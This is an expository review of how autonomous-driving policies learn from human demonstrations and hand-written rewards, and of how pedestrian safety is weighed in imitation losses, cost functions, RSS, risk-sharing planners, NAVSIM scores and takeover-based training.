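de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain the problem with a thought experiment about a pedestrian. A policy sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the policy learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, and a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is waiting for its own signal. With the dashboard masked, an identical network has to learn from the pedestrian instead, and drives well.

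Real cars have subtler misleading cues than that light, and the most common is the car's own recent motion. A car that has been slowing for half a second will probably keep slowing, whatever the reason. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* that compared two policies, identical except that one received the car's past positions. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better. But when it drove, it covered about half as much distance as the other and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied a lot.

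Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault that they call the inertia problem. A stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped for the next moment, so the policy learns to stay stopped and has trouble moving off again. That mistake is merely annoying, but a similar one could endanger a pedestrian. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy might learn to slow down because it is at a junction, if other vehicles in the recordings brake mostly at junctions. It could then respond sluggishly when a vehicle brakes somewhere else. Someone crossing between junctions would depend on that response. The paper also points out that pedestrians and pushchairs often appear together, so the perception stage may recognise a person partly by the pushchair.

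Larger datasets do not remove such correlations, because they hold in the new recordings too. An experimenter has to break them. De Haan and colleagues train a single network to drive under many guesses about which inputs matter. They then find the right guess by asking an expert about situations where the guesses lead to different actions, or by letting the network drive under different guesses and scoring the results. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes this kind of shortcut as an open problem in end-to-end driving.

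### A gap in yielding, copied four ways

Even a policy without any of these faults would copy the drivers' habits, and how it copied them would depend on technical choices that seem unrelated to fairness. In an example with invented numbers, two groups of pedestrians, A and B, wait at similar crosswalks. Drivers in the recordings yield to group A 60 percent of the time and to group B 45 percent of the time. A driver who yields covers 10 metres over the length of the plan, and a driver who does not yield covers 30 metres. Roadside studies have measured real gaps in yielding.

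| How the policy chooses its plan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the learned probabilities | Yields 60% of the time | Yields 45% of the time |
| Takes the likeliest action | Always yields | Never yields |
| Minimises squared distance | Always covers 18 metres | Always covers 21 metres |
| Minimises absolute distance | Always covers 10 metres, so yields | Always covers 30 metres, so never yields |

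Sampling reproduces the drivers' gap of 15 percentage points. Always taking the most likely action widens it to 100 points, because a 60 percent rate becomes 100 percent and a 45 percent rate becomes zero. Choosing actions this way is normal in driving policies. The policy that Shang and colleagues describe assigns a probability to each path in a fixed set and drives the most probable one.

The distance losses behave differently again if the policy can produce only one path. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average, which for group A is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18 metres. No recorded driver did that, and it could leave the car in the middle of the crosswalk. The prediction with the lowest absolute error is the median, which here is the majority choice. Codevilla and colleagues preferred absolute error because it tracks driving performance more closely than squared error. That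 is a sensible engineering reason, but in this example the choice of loss would decide whether anyone in group B gets to cross.

The policy can treat the groups differently only if its inputs distinguish them, either directly in the camera image or through something correlated with group membership, such as the neighbourhood. Without that information, a policy that always takes the most likely action yields to everyone or to nobody, depending on the mix of pedestrians. If the two groups appear equally often, drivers yield in 52.5 percent of all encounters, so the policy always yields. If three-quarters of the pedestrians belong to group B, drivers yield in 48.75 percent of encounters, so the policy never yields.

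### From what drivers did to what they value

Elluswamy's claim that a machine trained on human driving picks up human values requires a step from behaviour to values. Inverse reinforcement learning makes that step explicit. It starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward that would explain them. A common version assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, but not every time:

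P(yield) / P(drive on) = exp(R_yield − R_drive on)

where R is the reward of each option. With the invented rates above, the reward for yielding exceeds the reward for driving on by ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 for group A. For group B the difference is ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. Read as a statement of values, this means that drivers would rather let people in group A cross and would rather not wait for people in group B.

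But suppose that drivers value both groups equally and yield to 60 percent of the people they notice. They notice everyone in group A but miss a quarter of the people in group B, perhaps because group B's crosswalks are badly lit. They then yield to group B 0.75 × 0.60 = 45 percent of the time, the same rate as before. The recordings fit prejudice and poor lighting equally well, but the two problems need different remedies. Unless the modeller accounts for attention, haste and error, the method treats drivers' lapses as preferences.

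In driving research, adversarial imitation also learns a reward from demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell human driving from the policy's driving, and the policy earns reward when the discriminator classifies its driving as human. In *Learning Human-like Driving Policies from Real Interactive Driving Scenes*, Koeberle, Sabatini and colleagues compared this method with behaviour cloning at simulated merges, roundabouts and intersections. The cloned policy's collision rate ranged from 46.5 to 79 percent, depending on the type of road. With the learned reward, the rate fell to between 28 and 41 percent. Because the learned reward did not capture enough of the human aversion to crashing, their full method added a hand-written penalty for collisions. It also added a reward for moving forward and limited how much information the discriminator could use. Together,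 these changes reduced the collision rate to between 10 and 31 percent.

Developers could ask people which of two drives they prefer, which would record their opinions about driving rather than their habits. The reward learned from these answers could still be wrong. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned reward relied on the wrong features of the preferred behaviour, even with many comparisons.

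There is still a serious case for using human driving as a guide. Much of what good drivers know is tacit, and Foster and colleagues say a main reason to use imitation is that such skill is hard to turn into a reward. Hand-written rewards also only approximate good driving, and Koeberle and colleagues note that a policy can score highly on one and still behave unlike any human. That matters at a crosswalk, because pedestrians judge whether it is safe to step out by how a car approaches, and they learned to do this by watching human drivers.

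Predictability is a better reason to copy how drivers yield than how often they yield. A car can slow early and smoothly, as people expect, for every pedestrian. If it yields more often than local drivers do, a driver behind may not expect the stop. Developers can weigh that risk against the benefit to the person crossing, but the imitation loss does not include this trade-off.

The recordings are also one-sided evidence of what people value. They show the choices of drivers, who were often in a hurry and stood to lose time, while someone else bore most of the physical risk. A pedestrian who waits because nobody stops appears in the data as a person standing still. The driver who passed her might agree afterwards that he should have stopped, and many drivers are pedestrians later the same day. Some human driving habits come from limits that a machine does not share, since it can watch every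 side of the car at once and does not get tired.

Developers can go beyond what drivers did. *DriveZero* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can find better behaviour than the single course of action the human chose. To use this to make pedestrians safer, a developer has to specify what counts as better, including how long a passenger should be delayed so that a pedestrian can cross safely.

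## How pedestrian safety is written into the objective

A developer can specify how much delay to accept for a pedestrian's safety in the reward for reinforcement learning, a planner's cost function, or the score used to choose among the plans a network proposes. The mathematics is much the same in all three.

### A hidden crosswalk at two speeds

A parked van hides one end of a crosswalk from an approaching car. The car can pass at 50 km/h, or slow to 30 km/h for 100 metres. If somebody steps out, the car takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 7 m/s². It stops in a distance of

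d = 0.5 v + v² / (2 × 7)

where v is its speed in metres per second.

| | 50 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 6.9 m | 4.2 m |
| Braking distance | 13.8 m | 5.0 m |
| Total stopping distance | 20.7 m | 9.1 m |
| Time to cover 100 m | 7.2 s | 12.0 s |
| If a pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead | Hits her at 32 km/h | Stops 5.9 m short |

Slowing down costs 4.8 seconds. A planner that weighs this time against the danger might minimise

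cost = T + w × p × H

where T is the travel time in seconds, p is the probability of a collision, H is the harm it would do on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on harm. Suppose that someone steps out 15 metres ahead once in every 10,000 passes, and that being hit at 32 km/h counts as a harm of 0.25. Both numbers are invented. The cost is then 7.2 + 0.000025w at 50 km/h and 12.0 at 30 km/h. The two are equal when

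w = 4.8 / 0.000025 = 192,000.

The planner keeps to 50 km/h if the weight w is below 192,000 and slows down if it is higher. The weight is the number of seconds of travel time treated as equal to the worst possible harm to a pedestrian, so 192,000 means about 53 hours. A designer who sets w at 100,000 has therefore decided that preventing that harm is worth at most 28 hours of travel time. If people step out only once in a million passes, the planner slows down only when the weight is above 19.2 million, or about 222 days.

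A real planner compares more than two speeds. With a high enough weight on pedestrian safety, it would choose about 41 km/h here, because that is the highest speed at which the car can stop within 15 metres, and it loses only 1.6 seconds. Going slower is worthwhile only if people might also step out closer to the car.

### Weights, limits and rankings

The objective above is a weighted sum, the simplest way to state the trade-off. In a weighted sum, a large enough time saving can offset any amount of danger.

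A designer who finds that unacceptable can set a hard constraint instead, and let the planner minimise travel time only among plans whose risk stays below a limit. In the example, passing at 50 km/h carries a risk of p × H = 0.000025. A limit of 0.00002 forces the car to slow down, while a limit of 0.00003 allows it to continue at 50 km/h and gives it no reason to do better. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, show how reinforcement learning usually handles such a limit. Training looks for the policy π and the multiplier λ that solve

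max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of: J(π) − λ (D(π) − η)

where J is the expected reward, D is the expected total risk and η is the limit. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls once the policy is within it. When training settles, λ shows how much reward the policy gives up for the last unit of risk it avoids. A constraint therefore has an exchange rate too, but the training process finds it and the designer may never look at it.

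Under a strict ranking of goals, or lexicographic ordering, the planner first finds the plans that do best on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to choose among them. Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner by Wang and others that ranks road users by priority and reduces their collision risks in that order. If safety ranks above travel time at the hidden crosswalk, the car slows down even if someone is very unlikely to step out. It also has no reason to stop slowing at 30 km/h, since driving slower still would reduce the risk a little more. Taken literally, such a ranking leads to the "freezing robot problem", a term used in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022). Designers can avoid it by treating all risks below some level as equal, but to choose that level they must again decide how much danger to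 accept so that the car can move.

### Scores that one failure reduces to zero

A designer can also multiply scores together, so that a serious failure cancels everything else. NAVSIM, the benchmark in which most scenes had a failing path close to the human driver's, works this way. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula for its first version:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

Each component lies between 0 and 1. NC stands for no at-fault collision and DAC for staying in the drivable area, and a zero on either makes the total zero. The other three, progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), are combined in a weighted average. Time to collision is how long it would take to hit another road user if both kept their speed and direction. According to *NAVSIM* (2024), the score is named after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that used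 the same kind of score to choose its plans.

Multiplying by the collision score removes the trade-off between progress and collisions, but progress can still offset a near miss. Suppose one plan passes so close in front of a pedestrian that it scores zero on time to collision and full marks on everything else. Its total is 7/12, or 0.58. A plan that waits for her, makes no progress and gets full marks on everything else also scores 0.58. Any progress would put the waiting plan ahead. The penalty for waiting may be smaller in practice, because *NAVSIM* measures progress as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely achieve, and that planner might have waited too.

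The second version of the score multiplies in two more components, for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, and adds lane keeping and another comfort measure to the average. Neither version has a component for letting a waiting pedestrian cross.

The score also covers only four seconds of replayed traffic in each scene, as *S2Planner* (2026) explains. If nobody stepped out from behind the van in those four seconds, passing at 50 km/h gets full marks for safety and more for progress than slowing down does. The calculation omits the 1-in-10,000 chance that justified slowing down. Developers use the score for training as well as testing. *FlowR2A* (2026), for example, uses it to construct rewards.

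*S2Planner* warns against applying the formula to average component scores, because NAVSIM calculates the product for each scene and then averages the results. An average of 0.9 could come from a car that scores 0.9 in every scene, or from one that scores 1 in nine scenes out of ten and 0 in the tenth. Pedestrians would be much safer around the first car, so a developer who reports the average should also report how many scenes scored zero.

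### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua wanted a constraint that engineers could prove a car obeys. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They argued that road testing alone could not establish safety. Human driving causes about one fatal accident per million hours, and they expected society to demand that machines be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that level of safety through road testing would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would mean restarting the test.

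Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal idea of a duty of care into distances and required responses. It rests on five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something given and not taken, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

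d_min = max{ 0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρ a)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max) }

The rear car travels at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max. The formula gives the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's. With a stationary object ahead, no acceleration, and the other values from the crosswalk example, the result is 20.7 metres at 50 km/h, as in the table. If the car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it responds, it needs 23 metres.

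Whenever the gap falls below d_min, the car has to brake as the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car in front, as long as the front car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof holds no matter how the car plans its driving, so the rules can constrain a learned policy as well as a hand-written one.

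The parameters set the trade-off between safety and movement. A high b_max, the hardest braking the car assumes from the vehicle ahead, covers more emergencies but requires larger gaps. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and traffic could not flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

For pedestrians, the paper adapts the parameters and assigns priority by type of road. Pedestrians have priority on a typical residential street. Somebody standing there could set off in any direction, and with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², she would travel 50 centimetres before stopping again. The car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, the paper gives a distance of about 15 metres, although its stated parameters produce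 only about 5. At a signalled crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may assume she will stay on the pavement and can drive at normal speed "without worrying about the pedestrian". If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake, but it is not responsible for hitting her if she steps out later than that.

Hidden pedestrians are harder to account for. RSS requires a car to assume that someone may be anywhere it cannot see, moving at any speed, unless that would be unreasonable. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* gives the example of a child behind a parked car, where the car may assume that the child will not run out. What counts as reasonable depends on the location and on who has priority. A regulator could therefore require cars to expect people to walk out from behind a van at a crosswalk, but not from between parked cars elsewhere.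 At that crosswalk, this assumption determines whether the car has to slow down. Allowing the car to assume that nobody will step out has the same effect as setting p to zero in the weighted sum.

A car can follow every RSS rule, and so not be responsible for a crash, yet still hit a child it would have missed at a lower speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions can occur if all road users comply, but small children cannot be expected to comply. The researchers rightly argue that a car that prepares for every conceivable mistake could hardly move. However, this does not justify ignoring mistakes that are both common and deadly, such as a child running into the road, which driving instructors warn about.

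Other objections concern the proof. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that RSS states its rules in terms of motion rather than formal logic, so nobody can derive what they imply when combined. It adds that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to verify that RSS prevents collisions, but only along the road, whereas pedestrians usually move across it. The car can keep these distances only if it has detected the pedestrian. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites later versions that allow for uncertain perception.

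### Sharing out the remaining risk

A car that keeps its distance still has to choose where in the lane to drive, and moving away from a cyclist may bring it closer to an oncoming car. Geisslinger and colleagues designed a planner for this kind of choice. It generates many candidate paths, predicts where other road users are likely to go, and calculates the risk each path poses to each road user. The risk is the probability of a collision times its harm, R = p × H, at the most dangerous moment of the path.

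The harm estimate comes from a statistical model of American crash records and approximates the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted it separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as pedestrians. They left out age, gender and damage to property. The main input is how much the collision changes a person's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

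where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still at 30 km/h, her speed changes by 28.6 km/h and the car's by 1.4 km/h. Almost all of the harm therefore falls on her, even before the model takes her lack of protection into account.

The planner compares paths according to five principles:

- To minimise overall risk, it adds up everyone's risk and divides by the number of road users. This gives J_B.
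- To treat people equally, it takes the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, J_E.
- To protect the worst-off, it takes the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and raises it to a power of at least 1. This gives J_M.
- To reflect responsibility, it calculates J_R = Σ r_i R_i, where r_i is larger for people who create danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, and always less than 1.
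- To respect a maximum acceptable risk, it rejects any path above a limit R_max unless no other path is available.

The first four enter a weighted sum,

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R,

to which the planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort. If every path breaks the limit, it drops time and comfort and minimises risk alone. The design thus combines a weighted sum with a constraint, and switches to a strict ranking in an emergency.

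Small changes in these formulas can affect pedestrians in ways the principles do not suggest. For example, J_B divides by the number of road users, so a pedestrian with a risk of 0.1 adds 0.05 to it if there are two road users and only 0.01 if there are ten. Her safety therefore counts for less against the passengers' time on a busy street. The equality term can also make someone worse off without helping anybody. Suppose one path gives two pedestrians risks of 0.02 and 0.06, and another gives them 0.05 and 0.06. With equal weights, and the same greatest harm on both paths, J_B + J_E is 0.08 for the first path and 0.065 for the second. The planner would choose the second, which raises one pedestrian's risk and leaves the other's unchanged. A lower weight on equality would prevent this.

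The responsibility term is the most contentious because it reduces the weight on a pedestrian's safety if she breaks a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues want to discourage people from stepping in front of automated cars on the assumption that the cars will stop. They also assign some responsibility to motor vehicles for their mass alone, which favours pedestrians. But they acknowledge that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

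Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner, with equal weights, in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that minimised only its own risk and a standard version that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks that each version produced, the ethical planner imposed much less risk on other people than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. Vulnerable road users still carried more risk than anyone else, because a collision does them more harm. In the collisions that occurred, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused similar amounts of harm to other road users. The researchers attribute the difference between the risk and harm results partly to the small number of accidents. The test is therefore fair evidence that the planner reduces risk as it calculates it, but weak evidence that it prevents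 injuries. The test did not cover the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

### Training a policy with a limit on risk

Li and Okhrin brought the same harm model into reinforcement learning. They trained a policy called EthicAR on 1,300 recorded Waymo scenes and tested it on 75 others. The reward function gives points for keeping to a desired speed, making progress and driving smoothly, plus 25 points for reaching the destination. It deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road.

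A separate cost sums overall risk, inequality and the greatest harm, each weighted 3.33, and training keeps the expected total below a limit. Li and Okhrin also trained the policy more often on the events from which it still had the most to learn. The table shows the average risks under the strictest limit, alongside those for versions trained in other ways.

| How the policy was trained | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
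|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Everyone's risk as a penalty in the reward | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit on the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Counting other people's risk did not endanger the passengers. The policy that protected everyone also had the lowest risk to the car, probably because most dangerous situations threaten both the car and the people around it. The limit worked better than the penalty, but a penalty with a higher weight might have done as well, since training enforces a limit by adjusting a weight. The results varied widely between scenes, with a spread of 0.074 around the best average of 0.071.

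The figures for other road users combine cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so they do not show how much pedestrians gained. Most of the evidence on vulnerable road users comes from individual scenes. In one, the car follows a cyclist on a two-lane road with heavy oncoming traffic. The other versions tried to squeeze past, while EthicAR stayed behind and kept the risk to others at about 0.1. In another, EthicAR moved slightly left to give a cyclist more room. None of the four scenes Li and Okhrin describe in detail centres on a pedestrian.

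Several choices in the set-up could also make the results look better for pedestrians than they would be on the road. The cost calculation used the recorded future paths of pedestrians and cyclists, with some random noise, and the policy received everyone's position without perception errors. Li and Okhrin list a single set of harm coefficients, whereas Geisslinger and colleagues used separate ones for unprotected people. Li and Okhrin also gave pedestrians no extra weight in the risk cost, though they say doing so would be simple. The limit applies to the average over many drives, so a policy can meet it and still be very dangerous in a few.

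### Rewards that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) developed eight simple checks for faults in a reward function, applied them to published research on reinforcement learning for driving, and found faults in almost all of it.

One way to check a reward function is to see whether it ranks outcomes as nearly everyone would. For example, people would rather a car stayed parked than set off and crashed. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* tested nine reward functions this way, and seven gave the crash a higher total reward than staying parked. This can happen when the reward for the distance covered before the crash exceeds the penalty for crashing.

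Another check looks for the indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same reward. It works on Li and Okhrin's reward as well. Counting only the 25 points for arriving and the 15 for hitting a pedestrian, and giving a parked car zero, the crash probability p at the indifference point satisfies

25 (1 − p) − 15 p = 0, so p = 0.625.

Under this reward alone, a car that hit a pedestrian on 60 percent of its trips would score higher than one that never left the kerb. For driving and staying parked to score equally at one collision in a million trips, the penalty would have to be about 25 million. Penalties that are both huge and rare tend to make learning unstable, which is a practical reason to limit risk separately, as Li and Okhrin do.

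A reward can also leave out things that matter. If it penalises only collisions, passing a pedestrian with ten centimetres to spare scores the same as passing with two metres. Knox and colleagues list such missing attributes among the common faults. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise concludes that developers give too little attention to designing rewards and resolving conflicts between goals. It adds that the same problems affect the hand-written objectives of older systems.

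### Whether to price harm at all

Many people find it repugnant to weigh an injury to a pedestrian against a number of hours or a sum of money. A company that writes such a number into its software seems to have decided in advance whom it is willing to hurt and for how small a gain.

The trade-off remains even when the number is left out. A policy that copies drivers who pass the hidden crosswalk at 50 km/h behaves like a planner with a weight below 192,000, if the invented probabilities are right. An observer who could estimate those probabilities could work out a limit on the weight implied by any car's behavior, even if the car uses an end-to-end model with no explicit weight. Public authorities make the same kind of choice. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that setting an urban speed limit already means weighing an accepted level of risk against the flow of traffic.

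Stating the weight also helps because implicit weights are often inconsistent. A car may slow down a lot at a fairly safe crosswalk and hardly at all at a more dangerous one because the recorded drivers did. Moving some of the delay to the more dangerous crosswalk could reduce harm without making trips longer, but a designer can only find this improvement by comparing how much delay is added for a given reduction in risk at each crosswalk.

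This reply is convincing about whether to trade safety against time, since every moving car does, but less so about who should decide the rate. A driver who passes the crosswalk too fast may not have thought about the risk, whereas a company that gives safety a low weight has made a deliberate choice for a whole fleet. Geisslinger and colleagues leave their weights open and say that all road users should agree on them. Developers can also learn weights from people's ratings of recorded drives, and traffic law dictates some of the choices.

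### When a good reason conflicts with a rule

Even a well-chosen weight may not settle what a car should do when a traffic rule and common sense conflict. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes a layer that Lucas Suryana developed in his doctoral research at Delft University of Technology. The layer sits on top of a car's control system and accounts for people's reasons and expectations as well as safety and traffic rules. Suryana draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which holds that an intelligent system should work safely and take account of human values, intentions and interests.

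Suryana's example is a car behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. A car that only follows the rules stays behind the cyclist while a queue builds up. He argues that people understand why this becomes uncomfortable and adapt, and that automated cars should be able to recognise such reasons too. IO+ does not report how the layer weighs one person's reasons against another's, or how it performed in tests.

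In a similar situation, Li and Okhrin's car stayed behind a cyclist, which they count as a success. The two judgements are compatible, because their road had dense oncoming traffic and overtaking would have endangered people. On an empty road, crossing the line could be safer for the cyclist, because the car can leave more room.

When a car breaks a traffic rule, the kind of reason matters more than its strength. Crossing a painted line to give a cyclist space protects someone the car might hurt, whereas rolling past a pedestrian at a crosswalk because the drivers behind are impatient puts her at risk. A layer that only counted how many people would prefer the car to keep moving would nearly always let it pass her. A designer could instead let the car bend a rule only when doing so does not increase the risk to anyone outside it. This would allow the car to cross the line on an otherwise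 empty road but not to roll past the pedestrian.

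## Simulation experiments on copying, rewards and their combination

Researchers study what a reward adds to copying by training several versions of a policy on the same recordings and testing each one in simulation, where nobody is at risk. Waymo's *ChauffeurNet* (2018) relied mainly on imitation, supplemented by synthetic mistakes and collision losses. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), a Waymo team went on to use reinforcement learning. According to Shang and colleagues, the team started from an imitation policy and improved it in a simulation built from real driving data.

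### Adding a safety score to human paths

*DriveDPO*, the 2025 system by Shang and colleagues, combines human paths with the NAVSIM score. The training set has about 103,000 samples, each with camera images, lidar and the path the driver took over the next four seconds. The policy chooses among 8,192 fixed paths, which the researchers obtained by clustering human driving. They simulated every path in every scene to get its score, then trained the policy towards a target probability for each path. With their published weights, the target simplifies to

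p(a) ∝ S(a) × exp(−0.1 d(a))

where S(a) is the NAVSIM score of path a, between 0 and 1, and d(a) is its distance from the human path, taken over all points of the plan together. A path that scores zero gets no probability, however human it looks. Halving a path's score has the same effect as moving it about 2.5 metres further from the human path at each of its eight points. The score therefore counts for much more than resemblance.

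Shang and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two signals and tested all of them on about 12,000 other NAVSIM scenes. All scores are out of 100.

| Trained on | Total | No at-fault collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paths only | 82.5 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 77.5 |
| NAVSIM score only | 87.2 | 95.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 |
| Both | 88.8 | 97.9 | 93.6 | 84.0 |
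| Both, then preference tuning | 90.0 | 98.5 | 94.8 | 84.3 |

The policy trained only on the score had a higher total than the pure imitator, but it lost almost twice as many points for collisions (4.7 against 2.4). It made up for these losses by making more progress and leaving the road less often. Shang and colleagues say that a policy trained on rules alone tends to drive aggressively. A likely reason is that human paths include a safety margin that the score hardly rewards, so a policy trained on the score alone may pass so close to a pedestrian that a small error in locating her could cause a collision. The collision results are good evidence for keeping human demonstrations in training, at least with a reward this crude.

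The last row adds direct preference optimisation, a method developed for language models. The researchers draw 1,024 paths from the policy and pair the best of them, a_w, with a bad one, a_l. Training then minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log (π(a_w) / π_ref(a_w)) − log (π(a_l) / π_ref(a_l)) ] )

where π_ref is the policy before tuning, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy shifts probability from the bad path to the good one. For the bad path, the researchers take the one closest to the human path among those that score below 0.3, so the policy learns to reject plans that look human but are dangerous. With this choice the total reached 90.0, compared with 89.3 when they simply used the worst path. Tuning raised the collision score by 0.6 points, or roughly 70 of the 12,000 scenes.

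*DriveDPO* did much worse in closed-loop testing, where the system's actions affect the situations it faces next. Shang and colleagues trained a version for Bench2Drive, which has 220 short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. It completed only 31 percent of the routes in time and without a violation, although that was the best result of the five systems they compared.

### When the recorded driver is wrong

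A reward can also correct the demonstrations themselves. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, show a driver in NAVSIM's Singapore recordings going the wrong way in the opposite lane, and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. Their system, PaIR-Drive, has two parts that train separately. One copies human paths. The other starts from the human path and branches out from it, trying paths further left or right, faster or slower. NAVSIM's simulator scores the branches, and training raises the probability of those that score above the average of their group, in proportion to

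A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the score of branch i. On the road there is no human path to start from, so the second part branches out from the first part's plan, and a learned reward model selects the best result.

Lian and colleagues tested PaIR-Drive using DiffusionDrive, an existing imitation model, as the first part of the system. The total NAVSIM score rose from 88.1 to 91.2, and the collision score rose from 98.2 to 99.1, halving the points lost for collisions. Comfort fell from 100 to 94.1. With Transfuser, an older imitation model, the total rose from 84.0 to 89.7, while ordinary reinforcement learning applied after imitation reached 87.9.

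They then collected the test scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 on the newer version of the NAVSIM score, and let the second part improve on the human's own path. The total score in these scenes rose from 50.0 to 60.8. Lane keeping improved from 46.2 to 66.5 and compliance with traffic lights from 70.4 to 77.5, so most of the traffic-light violations remained.

The low-scoring drivers are an odder group under the older version of the score. In scenes where the human scored below 85, Lian and colleagues report that the human drivers had perfect scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and 99.6 for time to collision. They lost points mainly for progress, where they averaged 60.1. Some may have been driving needlessly slowly, but a driver who waited for somebody to cross could also be in this group. PaIR-Drive raised the progress score in these scenes to 62.5. Someone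 should watch the clips to see why the drivers were slow before a developer trains a car to improve on them.

The newer score also has a "human filter", which can exclude a component of the score wherever the recorded driver got zero for it. This is reasonable if the driver crossed a line to get around an obstacle. But if the driver ran a red light, a policy may lose no points for doing the same.

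### Learning from takeovers

Ren and colleagues, who replaced drivers' late corrections with better-scoring alternatives, tested the result in 596 takeover scenes held out of training. They reconstructed each scene in three dimensions so the simulator could render what the cameras and lidar would record from the car's new position. A run counted as a success if the car avoided other road users, obstacles and kerbs and its planned paths were valid.

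The model already deployed in the cars succeeded in 70.9 percent of the 587 valid scenes. Training it to copy the drivers raised this to 75.3 percent, and training on the improved targets raised it to 81.6 percent. Copying alone made the car slightly worse at handling vehicles that cut in and at passing obstacles when there was oncoming traffic. Human driving was still often a good guide. Ren and colleagues got better results when they replaced 34 percent of the recorded paths before a takeover than when they replaced 78 percent.

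In one of their examples, a pedestrian walks into the car's path. The deployed model braked at about 2.5 m/s² and hit her. The retrained model braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8 m/s², slowed almost to a stop, let her pass and drove on. From 30 km/h, the harder braking alone shortens the braking distance from 13.9 metres to 9.1. But this is a single scene that the researchers chose. The five kinds of situation they report results for, such as junctions and cut-ins, don't include one about pedestrians.

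*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes TakeVLA, a system trained with takeovers by a program instead of a human driver. The program, PDM-Lite, is a rule-based planner with full information about the simulated world. TakeVLA starts from a vision-language model already trained on about 3.1 million frames of PDM-Lite's driving. PDM-Lite then supervises the model and takes over for 2.5 seconds when the model fails to slow behind another vehicle, when a collision is less than a second away, or when the car is stuck in traffic.

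The model also learns from the second before each takeover. No corrective action exists for that second, so the researchers train the model to produce a sentence instead, such as an instruction to stop at once to avoid a collision. The model's driving depends on the language it produces, so the earlier warning should lead to earlier braking. Finally, the model practises in two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. Its reward is reduced by its distance from the program's path, and by a further 30 if it overlaps with another road user.

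After three rounds, the share of Bench2Drive routes that the model completed in time and without a violation rose from 64.8 to 73.7 percent. The average time to collision increased from 7.2 to 8.1 seconds. Without the deduction for collisions, the first round produced an average of 7.5 seconds instead of 8.2, so the deduction contributed to the increase. However, the average covers everyone the car approaches within 100 metres, and most of those encounters are harmless, so it could rise even if the number of very close passes stayed the same.

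On routes that test giving way, the success rate stayed at 50 percent, while PDM-Lite reached 80 percent. Every system's score in this category is a multiple of ten, which suggests that the category has only about ten routes, too few to reveal a modest improvement. The published scores do not separate pedestrians from other road users.

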